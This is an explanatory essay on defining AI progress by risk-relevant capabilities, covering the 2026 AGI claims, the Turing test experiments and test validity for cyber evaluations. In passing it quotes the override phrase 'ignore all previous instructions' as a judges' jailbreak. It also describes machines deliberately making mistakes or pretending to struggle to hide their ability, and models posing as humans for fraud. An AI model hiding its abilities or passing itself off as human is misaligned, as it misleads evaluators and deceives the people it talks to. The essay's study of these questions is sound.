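# Defining AI progress by the capabilities that matter for risk, not by likeness to humans

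## What counts as progress in AI, and why does the definition matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no single agreed measure of progress. People judge AI systems by how well they pass as human, by what they can do, or by what they change in the world, and a system can look advanced by one standard and backward by another. The choice of standard matters in practice because forecasts, safety rules and commercial contracts all refer to levels of AI progress, and people need to be able to tell when AI has reached them. The best-known such level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with broad abilities at or above a human level, though researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition.

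Their disagreement became front-page news in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a stake in the matter, because Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as The Next Web pointed out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Less than two weeks before his post, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares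 AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

A commercial interest does not make a claim false, but neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, which is a bigger problem. The AGI Society noted this omission in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

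Musser put the question to other researchers for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and got incompatible answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which rules out today's models. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. All three could accept every one of Astra's test results and still disagree about AGI, because Agüera y Arcas judges by breadth, Bach by efficiency in learning and Goertzel by originality.

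### Three kinds of definition

An imitation-based definition counts AI as successful when people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The standard example is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to identify the machine in a text conversation. A capability-based definition depends on what a system can do under stated conditions, however it does it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An impact-based definition depends on how AI changes the economy, society or the balance of power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of world output growing by 10% a year in its briefing *AGI*.

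Suppose a developer builds a system that finds flaws in software better than any human expert but cannot hold a conversation. It would fail Turing's test after one exchange, because a judge who typed a greeting and got back a list of memory errors would know it was a machine. By that standard, a friendly chatbot with no knowledge of security would be the better system.

Under a capability-based definition, whether a system qualifies depends on which capability the definition names. The system does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because finding flaws is one kind of work and the charter requires most kinds. It would meet a definition worded as "finds unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help."

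An impact-based definition gives no answer yet, because the same system could have very different effects depending on who uses it and how prepared everybody else is. While it sits unused on the developer's servers, it changes nothing. If software companies use it to repair their products, the economic statistics may barely move. If a criminal group gets a copy and finds flaws in hospital or payment systems before anybody repairs them, the change could be large and quick.

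The example is artificial, but it shows why people who work on risk tend to define progress by capabilities. The system is no less dangerous because it can't chat, and anyone who measures progress by impact would have to wait for the harm to happen. *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, makes the same argument about abilities such as manipulation and deception, which pose the same risks whether they come from "real understanding" or sophisticated pattern matching. But we can know what a system can do without knowing how likely it is to cause harm.

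### Concepts, operational definitions and thresholds

Skill at finding software flaws is a concept, a general idea that most people understand but that has no exact boundaries. An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. For this skill, the procedure might be to give the system 200 programs in which security engineers have planted flaws, allow it 24 hours without internet access, and measure the share of flaws it finds. A threshold is a stated level of such a measure at which a duty, safeguard or review begins. For example, a rule might require developers to restrict access to any system that finds more than 80% of the flaws.

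Each step can go wrong. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so a high score may overstate the model's skill. Scores also depend on the test conditions. On Astra's launch day, the ARC Prize foundation published two very different scores for the model on the same puzzle test, depending on which software connected it to the puzzles. The 80% figure is a decision about how much risk to accept, which testing cannot settle.

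Most definitions of AGI describe a concept without giving a way to measure it. *Intelligence* lists the questions that OpenAI's charter and similar formulas leave open, such as which humans the system has to outperform and which tasks count as economically valuable. Nobody could design a test from the charter's sentence alone. Brockman seems to know this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he praised Turing for sidestepping the undefined word "intelligent" with an operational definition. Later he called AGI "this blurry thing" and predicted that Astra, or the model before or after it, would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but he did not offer a way to measure that threshold.

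### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1997 in a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which METR quotes, covered machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to apply general knowledge and fit to stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". So the earliest definition already mixed likeness to humans (the brain) with capability (the operations). Hardly anyone noticed the paper, according to the history of the term by Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

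Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in the early 2000s. He was working with Goertzel and others on a book about systems that could handle many kinds of problem, unlike the machine learning of the day, which mastered one narrow task at a time. Goertzel had considered calling such systems "real AI" or "strong AI", and Legg suggested AGI instead. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus also credits Peter Voss with coining the term. Goertzel's definition in the book required, among other things, a "reasonable degree of self-understanding" and the ability to learn to solve new problems. How much self-understanding counted as reasonable hardly mattered, because they wanted a name for an unfashionable research programme and nobody stood to gain or lose money on the exact day that AGI arrived.

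Shane Legg put the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015, and its 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In 2023, a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 could be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, distanced himself from that paper and around the start of 2025 called AGI "a very sloppy term".

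The popular meaning of AGI has also come to imply greater ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, AI far beyond any human. But how broad a system is is separate from how well it performs. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow.

### What people need a definition for

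A vague definition can usefully guide research for years, as AGI did for Legg and Goertzel, if it points people towards problems worth their time. People disagree about whether AGI still does this. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that focusing on such a contested notion undermines the field's ability to choose effective goals.

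A forecast needs more precision, because someone has to decide later whether it came true. Kahn describes an earlier declaration of AGI that Huang made in March 2026, in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman had proposed an unusually concrete test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. He asked whether that might happen within five to twenty years. Huang answered that it was already possible, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. That omission let Huang claim success even though the test named a figure. Later in the conversation, he put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have set a more demanding test, in which an AI must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks to count as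 strong evidence of generality.

A definition meant to trigger a safeguard must apply before the harm occurs and rely on evidence that a developer can gather in time. For example, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. Axios reported that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing and had reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could take these steps without settling whether Astra was AGI.

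A contract that depends on AGI needs a definition that parties with opposed interests will both accept. OpenAI and Microsoft looked for one for almost seven years, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle when that point had been reached. Under a 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information later uncovered, AGI would arrive once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its early investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers could still have argued for a long time about whether OpenAI had met this test, because it depended on the ability to generate profits rather than on profits in the accounts.

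The companies then tried leaving the decision to an independent expert panel. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, the panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel had done so. Six months later, the companies stopped using AGI to determine when the payments would end and set a date instead. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause.

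At the Astra briefing, four months after that, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh, since Brockman may have meant what he said. But on the published terms, a formal declaration in late 2025 would have gone to an expert panel, with Microsoft's revenue at stake, while one in September 2026 would have had no financial consequence.

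### The objection from value judgements

Some critics doubt that better drafting could produce a neutral definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes a thing and evaluates it. Health is another. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having.

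Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find decisions about what to value throughout the literature on AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which assumes that other work matters less. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee, whereas *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see that omission as a choice to value mental tasks above physical ones. *Levels of AGI* also judges outcomes and ignores whether a machine thinks in a humanlike way, a choice that can influence research funding as well as vocabulary. It was meant only to provide a common language for comparing models, but it ended up arguing about which tasks people should value. One could add the definition that Marcus and more than thirty co-authors signed, which uses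 "a well-educated adult" as its standard and so raises the question of whose education counts.

This seems right about the word "intelligence", but it does not follow that measurement is hopeless, and the three critics do not say so. They want the values stated openly and more people involved in choosing them. Doctors can disagree about what health is and still get the same reading for a patient's blood pressure. Similarly, people with opposed values can use the same test to settle questions about narrow capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a well-protected network without help.

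Defining progress by risk still requires value judgements. Somebody has to decide which harms are severe enough to test for, and at what level of ability a developer must act. OpenAI made both decisions for Astra under its own policy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when large corporations alone promote their visions of AGI, some values win through power, without legitimacy. The same concern applies to a company's list of dangerous capabilities.

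## What does it show when a machine passes as human?

Imitation-based definitions of AI progress go back to a game for three people, which Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most researchers have since dropped the part about gender. In the standard version, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to decide which one is.

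Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" To answer that question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. The game instead has a set procedure that produces a result. It ignores the machine's body and voice but lets the interrogator ask about almost any human activity. Turing's own examples cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after half a minute the witness gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later writes that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away.

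Turing considered it a very strong objection to the imitation game that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied only that nobody need worry about this if some machine did play the game well. So the game would provide strong evidence if a machine passed but little if it failed.

Turing did not set a clear pass mark. The 70% that people often quote comes from his forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. A machine that fools 30% of judges meets that forecast, but judges still identify it correctly most of the time.

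### The rules decide how hard the test is

The best-known attempt to stage the game was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019 with funding from the American inventor Hugh Loebner. Judges exchanged typed messages with programs and with people, then ranked them by how human they seemed. The top program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, whether or not it had fooled anybody. Nobody won the two larger prizes Loebner promised, which were $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in text and $100,000 for the first that they could not tell from a person with sound and images.

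In the early contests each witness talked about a single topic, and the organisers asked judges to avoid "trickery or guile". According to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, the winning program in 1991, whose topic was whimsical conversation, convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Three judges thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, and at least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much.

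Machines often pass as human in short, casual games. In the online game Human or Not?, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, and those who had a bot recognised it only 60% of the time, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own test, people and AI models chatted in groups of four for three minutes. The 17 human participants were 72% accurate at telling people from models, but the models were small and wrote messages more than three times as long as the people's.

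Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, measured how much the rules matter by giving one model an easy test and a hard one. In the easy test, judges chatted with the AI in one window for two minutes, then guessed whether it was human. In the hard one, they had five minutes and two windows, one with the AI and one with a person who was trying to help them. They also had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and could double their 50-cent fee by choosing correctly. When the AI was told to act like a person, with typos, slang and sarcasm, 18 of 41 judges (44%) were right in the easy test and 22 of 31 (71%) in the hard one. Without those instructions, accuracy was 68% in the easy test and 93% in the hard one.

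These groups were small, and because the researchers changed several rules at once, nobody can tell which change mattered. The model was also tiny for 2025, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But that makes the easy result more striking, because a model small enough to run on a phone fooled most of its judges.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

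By 2024, language models with suitable instructions often passed as human when the judge talked to only one witness. GPT-4 did so in 54% of chats and its successor GPT-4o in 77%. Jones and Bergen (2026) argue in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that Turing's version with two witnesses is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. Earlier three-party tests support this, since judges caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

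Jones and Bergen, who first posted their results in 2025, registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the human and gave a reason. The machines replied after a delay that depended on the length of the messages, so that speed would not expose them. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

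The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules to turn a person's words into a reply. All three language models received a basic prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. It also included the rules and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played some games with a persona prompt, which added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

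They then calculated each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose it over the real person. If judges cannot tell the two apart, the win rate should be about 50%. They also ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
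|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people it played against, and they could not reliably tell LLaMa from a person. Tripling the time did not solve this, although the median conversation rose to 22 messages. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges were paying at least some attention.

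Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which makes the test easier to pass with a small sample. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, which counts as indistinguishable from a person, but it would have failed if it had won at the same rate over twice as many games. If Turing's forecast were the pass mark, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would both pass even with the basic prompt, since each fooled judges more than 30% of the time overall. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so its pass does not depend on the sample size or on which pass mark is used.

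Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them, and that they had no quiz and no bonus for being right. They argue that something was wrong with the set-up because a quarter of judges mistook ELIZA for a human. Jones and Bergen found that many of those judges gave ELIZA's sarcasm or rudeness as their reason, since it did not fit their idea of an AI. That explains the mistakes but hardly shows that the judges were good at the job. An experiment with paid, practised judges and a current model would be more conclusive, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest testing incentives, training and experts.

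### A pass depends on the judge

A machine can seem more human than a real person, according to Jones and Bergen, because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Real people vary in how well they fit that idea, and a machine with a carefully chosen persona can fit it better than the average stranger does. The real witnesses might have done just as well if somebody had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old. This is a better explanation of why judges do worse than chance than the one from Rahimov and colleagues, who commented on Jones and Bergen's earlier study. They say that a machine can't seem more human than a human, and that such results are a sign of a faulty experiment.

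If that is right, a machine can pass even when its conversation differs from a person's, because the judge may overlook the differences. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving software 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original human judges had been right about 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of word choice, was right about 89%. The persona made the language models less accurate, as it had the people. Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, but GPTZero's stayed about the same. The best of these programs were newer than the machines they identified and may have seen similar text in training, so they could have more trouble with current models.

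*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more carefully, though it used written answers rather than live chat. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding, and then 3,824 people and the models themselves tried to tell the answers apart. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation could distinguish human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. The newer model therefore wrote a little more like a person, but its answers still contained most of the evidence that a model had written them.

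Human judges became much worse at telling the AI's answers from the human's. On a scale where zero means guessing, their score for picking out the AI's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their score for picking out the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. As a judge, GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks, partly by detecting the denser punctuation and fewer typos in its own answers. GPT-5 came close to passing on the second task when humans judged, but failed badly on both when it was the judge.

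### Block's machine, French's questions and artificial flight

Philosophers had doubts about the test long before any machine could pass it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass any test of that length, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Turing had briefly considered a simpler trick, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and trusted follow-up questions to expose it, but Block's machine would have the answers to those stored too.

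Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would need too many stored replies. Suppose a judge could type only 1,000 sensible things at each turn. A conversation with four such turns, about the median in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, would need a trillion stored replies for the last turn alone. Eleven turns, as in the fifteen-minute games, would need 10^33, and an hour at the same pace would need far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, and his point was about what is possible in principle. If a machine could behave perfectly without intelligence, then intelligence has to depend partly on how the behaviour is produced.

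People who judge AI by what it can do can easily accept this conclusion. Block's machine is still a useful warning against generalising too far from a test, because it converses perfectly for an hour and then cannot reply at all.

Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test detects only human intelligence. In his version, the interrogator asks what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form by living a human life. For example, the interrogator might ask how good an invented word would be as the name of a breakfast cereal or a child's teddy bear. Most people have an opinion without knowing why. The interrogator first surveys a group of people, then checks which witness's answers are closer to theirs. French thought that these questions would always expose a machine that had not lived a human life, however intelligent it was.

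Language models have weakened the prediction, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing full of such associations. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including word association, and found that the systems are getting closer to human performance. But French's argument about the value of the test has held up well. A judge who collects statistics first can still catch a strong model, as Zhao and colleagues did, and the features that expose it may be commas and a lack of typos, which don't show how well the model understood the stories.

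In a 1995 paper, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to imitation as a goal for AI research. They compared AI with artificial flight, where inventors who copied birds made little progress and success came from studying the principles of flight. If the test for an aircraft were whether observers mistook it for a bird, an airliner would fail, and engineers would waste time adding feathers that aircraft don't need to fly.

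Turing could answer that he never asked engineers to aim only at his test. Still, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without teaching it anything about any subject, so it seems to have improved only the model's imitation of humans. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes like a human would, which he doesn't think is the sort of intelligence Turing had in mind.

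### Would a longer test with experts do better?

Defenders of the test can reply that these complaints are about bad judges and short chats. A judge can ask about anything that fits into text and follow up on a weak answer. An expert with a whole day could ask the witnesses to find a fault in a program, defend a historical argument or learn the rules of an invented game. Tricks would not be enough to pass, so the long version would test almost every intellectual ability. Rahimov and colleagues also want to add images, sound, programming tasks, internet access and human witnesses who are experts in their fields. Some forecasting questions specify long, adversarial versions for the same reason.

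This reply works against Block's machine, and interactive questioning is indeed harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. But judges do not question machines in this way unless somebody makes them. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the machine to ignore all previous instructions. Those methods may catch a machine without revealing much about its abilities.

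The long test also can't show how far a machine exceeds human experts. Suppose the judge gives both witnesses a program with a hidden security flaw. The human expert needs six hours to find it and the machine needs four minutes. To pass, the machine has to wait or pretend to struggle, so the judge never learns how good it is. A researcher would learn more by giving the machine the program and timing it, with no human to imitate. Adding expert tasks to the Turing test makes it a better test of ability mainly because the tasks themselves are good tests, but requiring the machine to imitate a human then hides some of its ability.

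### Two ways to misjudge risk

If the Turing test were used as a general alarm for dangerous AI, weak systems would cause false alarms. ELIZA beat a real person in more than a quarter of the five-minute games on Prolific. The one-billion-parameter Llama did better in its two-minute test, and neither system could do serious harm in areas such as cybersecurity or biology. GPT-4o with the basic prompt scored no better than ELIZA, even though it can write working software and ELIZA can only rearrange its partner's sentences.

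The alarm would also miss very capable systems. Developers usually train their chatbots to say that they are AI when asked, and a model that does so fails immediately. A model can also fail by knowing too much, as the Shakespeare expert did in 1991. In Jones and Bergen's games, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons judges gave for deciding who was human. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with both prompts, yet its win rate was 36% with one and 73% with the other. A score that changes that much with a few lines about slang is close to useless as a measure of the model's general abilities.

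### Impersonation as a dangerous capability

The test measures the right thing for one kind of harm, which depends on people falsely believing that a person is writing. Examples include running a romance scam, talking a help desk into resetting a password, and flooding a public consultation with invented supporters. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of a model's ability to create that false belief, and they borrow the phrase "counterfeit people" for systems that have this ability. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to get at others' social security numbers, votes or money. Hager and colleagues list fraud, misinformation and fake public support among the harms.

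For this purpose, the persona prompt is no longer a weakness in the experiment, because a fraudster would write one too. The 73% measured with the prompt is therefore the relevant figure, and the 36% measured without it understates the danger.

In some respects the test is stricter than real life. The judges knew one of their two partners was a machine, were trying to identify it, and had a real person to compare it with. Somebody who gets a friendly message from a stranger has none of these advantages. In other respects the test is too easy. A romance scam can last for months, and a fraudster posing as somebody's daughter has to convince a parent who knows her well. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of one or several hours to estimate how well models could keep up such an operation. The fraudster also has to get the victim to send money, and a test of whether judges can identify the human does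 not measure that.

The danger also depends on how well people can protect themselves. Jones and Bergen found that neither age, knowledge of language models, nor regular chatbot use consistently made people better at telling machines from humans, so familiarity may not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, though not human ones. Detection software helps more, but it also has gaps. GPTZero, the best detector that Hager and colleagues tested, was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

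## How can we tell whether a test measures what it claims to measure?

Turing's game replaced a definition of thinking with a procedure. The American physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed something similar for all of science in 1927. He argued that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. Under this view, if you know how to measure the length of any object, you know everything about what "length" means.

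Bridgman's own work led him to this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). His Harvard laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anybody had reached before, and every existing gauge broke. He had to invent new gauges, and so had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. Einstein's work also impressed him, because it showed that physicists had long talked about distant events happening at the same time without specifying how to check.

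Operationalism is useful because it makes people state what they would do to find something out, but it runs into difficulty when there are two procedures. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman accepted that these were strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. He let scientists keep one name if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but only as a practical convenience. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless supply of lengths and temperatures and no simple account of how they fit together. Donald Gillies also pointed out that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it is any good.

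Suppose one laboratory tests the hacking ability of AI models with a multiple-choice quiz about computer security, and another tells the models to break into a practice network. A model gets 90% on the quiz and never gets into the network. A strict operationalist has to say that the model has a lot of one ability and none of another, and that neither laboratory is mistaken. Most people would call the quiz a poor test of hacking, which requires an idea of hacking that goes beyond both tests. Bridgman later admitted that his statement about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

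### Validating a test through a network of predictions

Psychologists embraced operationalism because they wanted to study states such as hunger and anxiety without relying on people's reports about their own minds. Edward Tolman, for example, defined his rats' hunger as the time since their last feeding. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained why this definition would not satisfy a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need. Two rats that last ate six hours ago may have used very different amounts of energy since.

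Hunger in this sense is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and researchers infer from test results. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading a test's scores as a measure of the named construct. To show how a researcher could establish it, Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test meant to measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) But the test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at that news.

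So the researcher collects more evidence. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety disorder score higher than other people. If the test measured ambition, one would expect the scores to be related to social class and career aims, but they have almost no relation to either. None of these results would settle the matter alone, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

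Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the relations that a theory predicts for a construct. Given such a network, a test can be wrong, because its scores can fail to behave as the network predicts. The standard first used to judge a test can also turn out to be wrong. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Today we trust the thermometer over the hand because it gives nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material and physics explains why mercury expands. The same theory lets physicists talk about the temperature of the sun, which no mercury thermometer could measure. This answers Bridgman's worry about multiple procedures, but only where a good theory connects them.

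One weakness of the method is that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Another is that people who mean different things by a word will not accept the same evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study that convinces one of them that a test is good may convince the other that it is bad.

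Messick (1987) took the idea further in *Validity*, arguing that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that it concerns how people interpret and use a score. Both evidence and consequences count in judging it. The security quiz might be a good way to find out whether a model knows the field's vocabulary, but using it to decide whether to release that model to the public could be dangerous. We therefore can't judge whether the quiz is valid until somebody says what they plan to conclude from the score. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower.

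### Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Researchers still use separate names for different kinds of evidence about validity. Suppose a developer builds a new test of hacking ability from fifty practice break-ins.

The test has content validity if its tasks cover the important parts of the ability it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl recommend defining the whole range of relevant tasks and sampling from it systematically. If all fifty break-ins involve websites, the test doesn't show how well the AI can attack factory control systems.

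A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other good tests of the same or a similar ability. For example, models that do best at the fifty break-ins should also do well on another laboratory's practice network.

A test has discriminant validity if its results differ enough from those of tests for other things. If a hacking test based on break-ins ranks models in exactly the same order as a test of following long instructions, the developer has no evidence that it measures hacking in particular.

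A test has predictive validity if its results predict something outside the test that should depend on the ability it claims to measure, such as how many previously unknown flaws the same models find in real software over the next six months.

A test can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, scores on two quizzes copied from the same textbook would match almost perfectly, but both quizzes could fail to predict what a model does on a live network.

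### From "a serious cyberattack" to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI poses the same problem that social scientists face when they measure democracy or ideology. They adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which links the term to observable things. The instrument is the tasks, procedures and scoring rules that put the definition into practice. The measurements are the resulting numbers. The phrase "able to carry out a serious cyberattack" illustrates how something can be lost at each step.

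**Background concept.** A hospital manager who hears that a model is "able to carry out cyberattacks" may think of criminals who lock patient records and demand a ransom. A central banker may think of forged payments, and an intelligence officer of a spy who reads a ministry's email undetected for two years. People also disagree about what "able" means. Some would count a model only if it could run the attack alone, while others would count one that could coach a teenager through it. The background concept still includes all of these meanings, but nobody could test for them all at once.

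Suppose the evaluators settle on this **systematised concept**: "without human help, the model gets from an ordinary internet connection to full control of a medium-sized company's network within a week, while a competent security team is defending it." They can now say what would count as success, but their definition excludes the teenager with a coach, the two-year spying operation, and any attack that begins with a phone call to a gullible employee. It also drops most of the word "serious", since taking control of a network does no harm until somebody uses that control. The evaluators may have good reasons for each choice, but a model that fails under this definition could still be dangerous in the ways they left out.

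The evaluators build a simulated network of thirty machines, connect the model to the usual hacking tools, and give it ten attempts. They leave out a round-the-clock security team because it is expensive, which makes the test easier than the definition requires. They also cap the computing available for each attempt, which may make the test harder, because a rich attacker could pay for more. If the software that connects the model to its tools keeps crashing, the test will partly measure that software's reliability.

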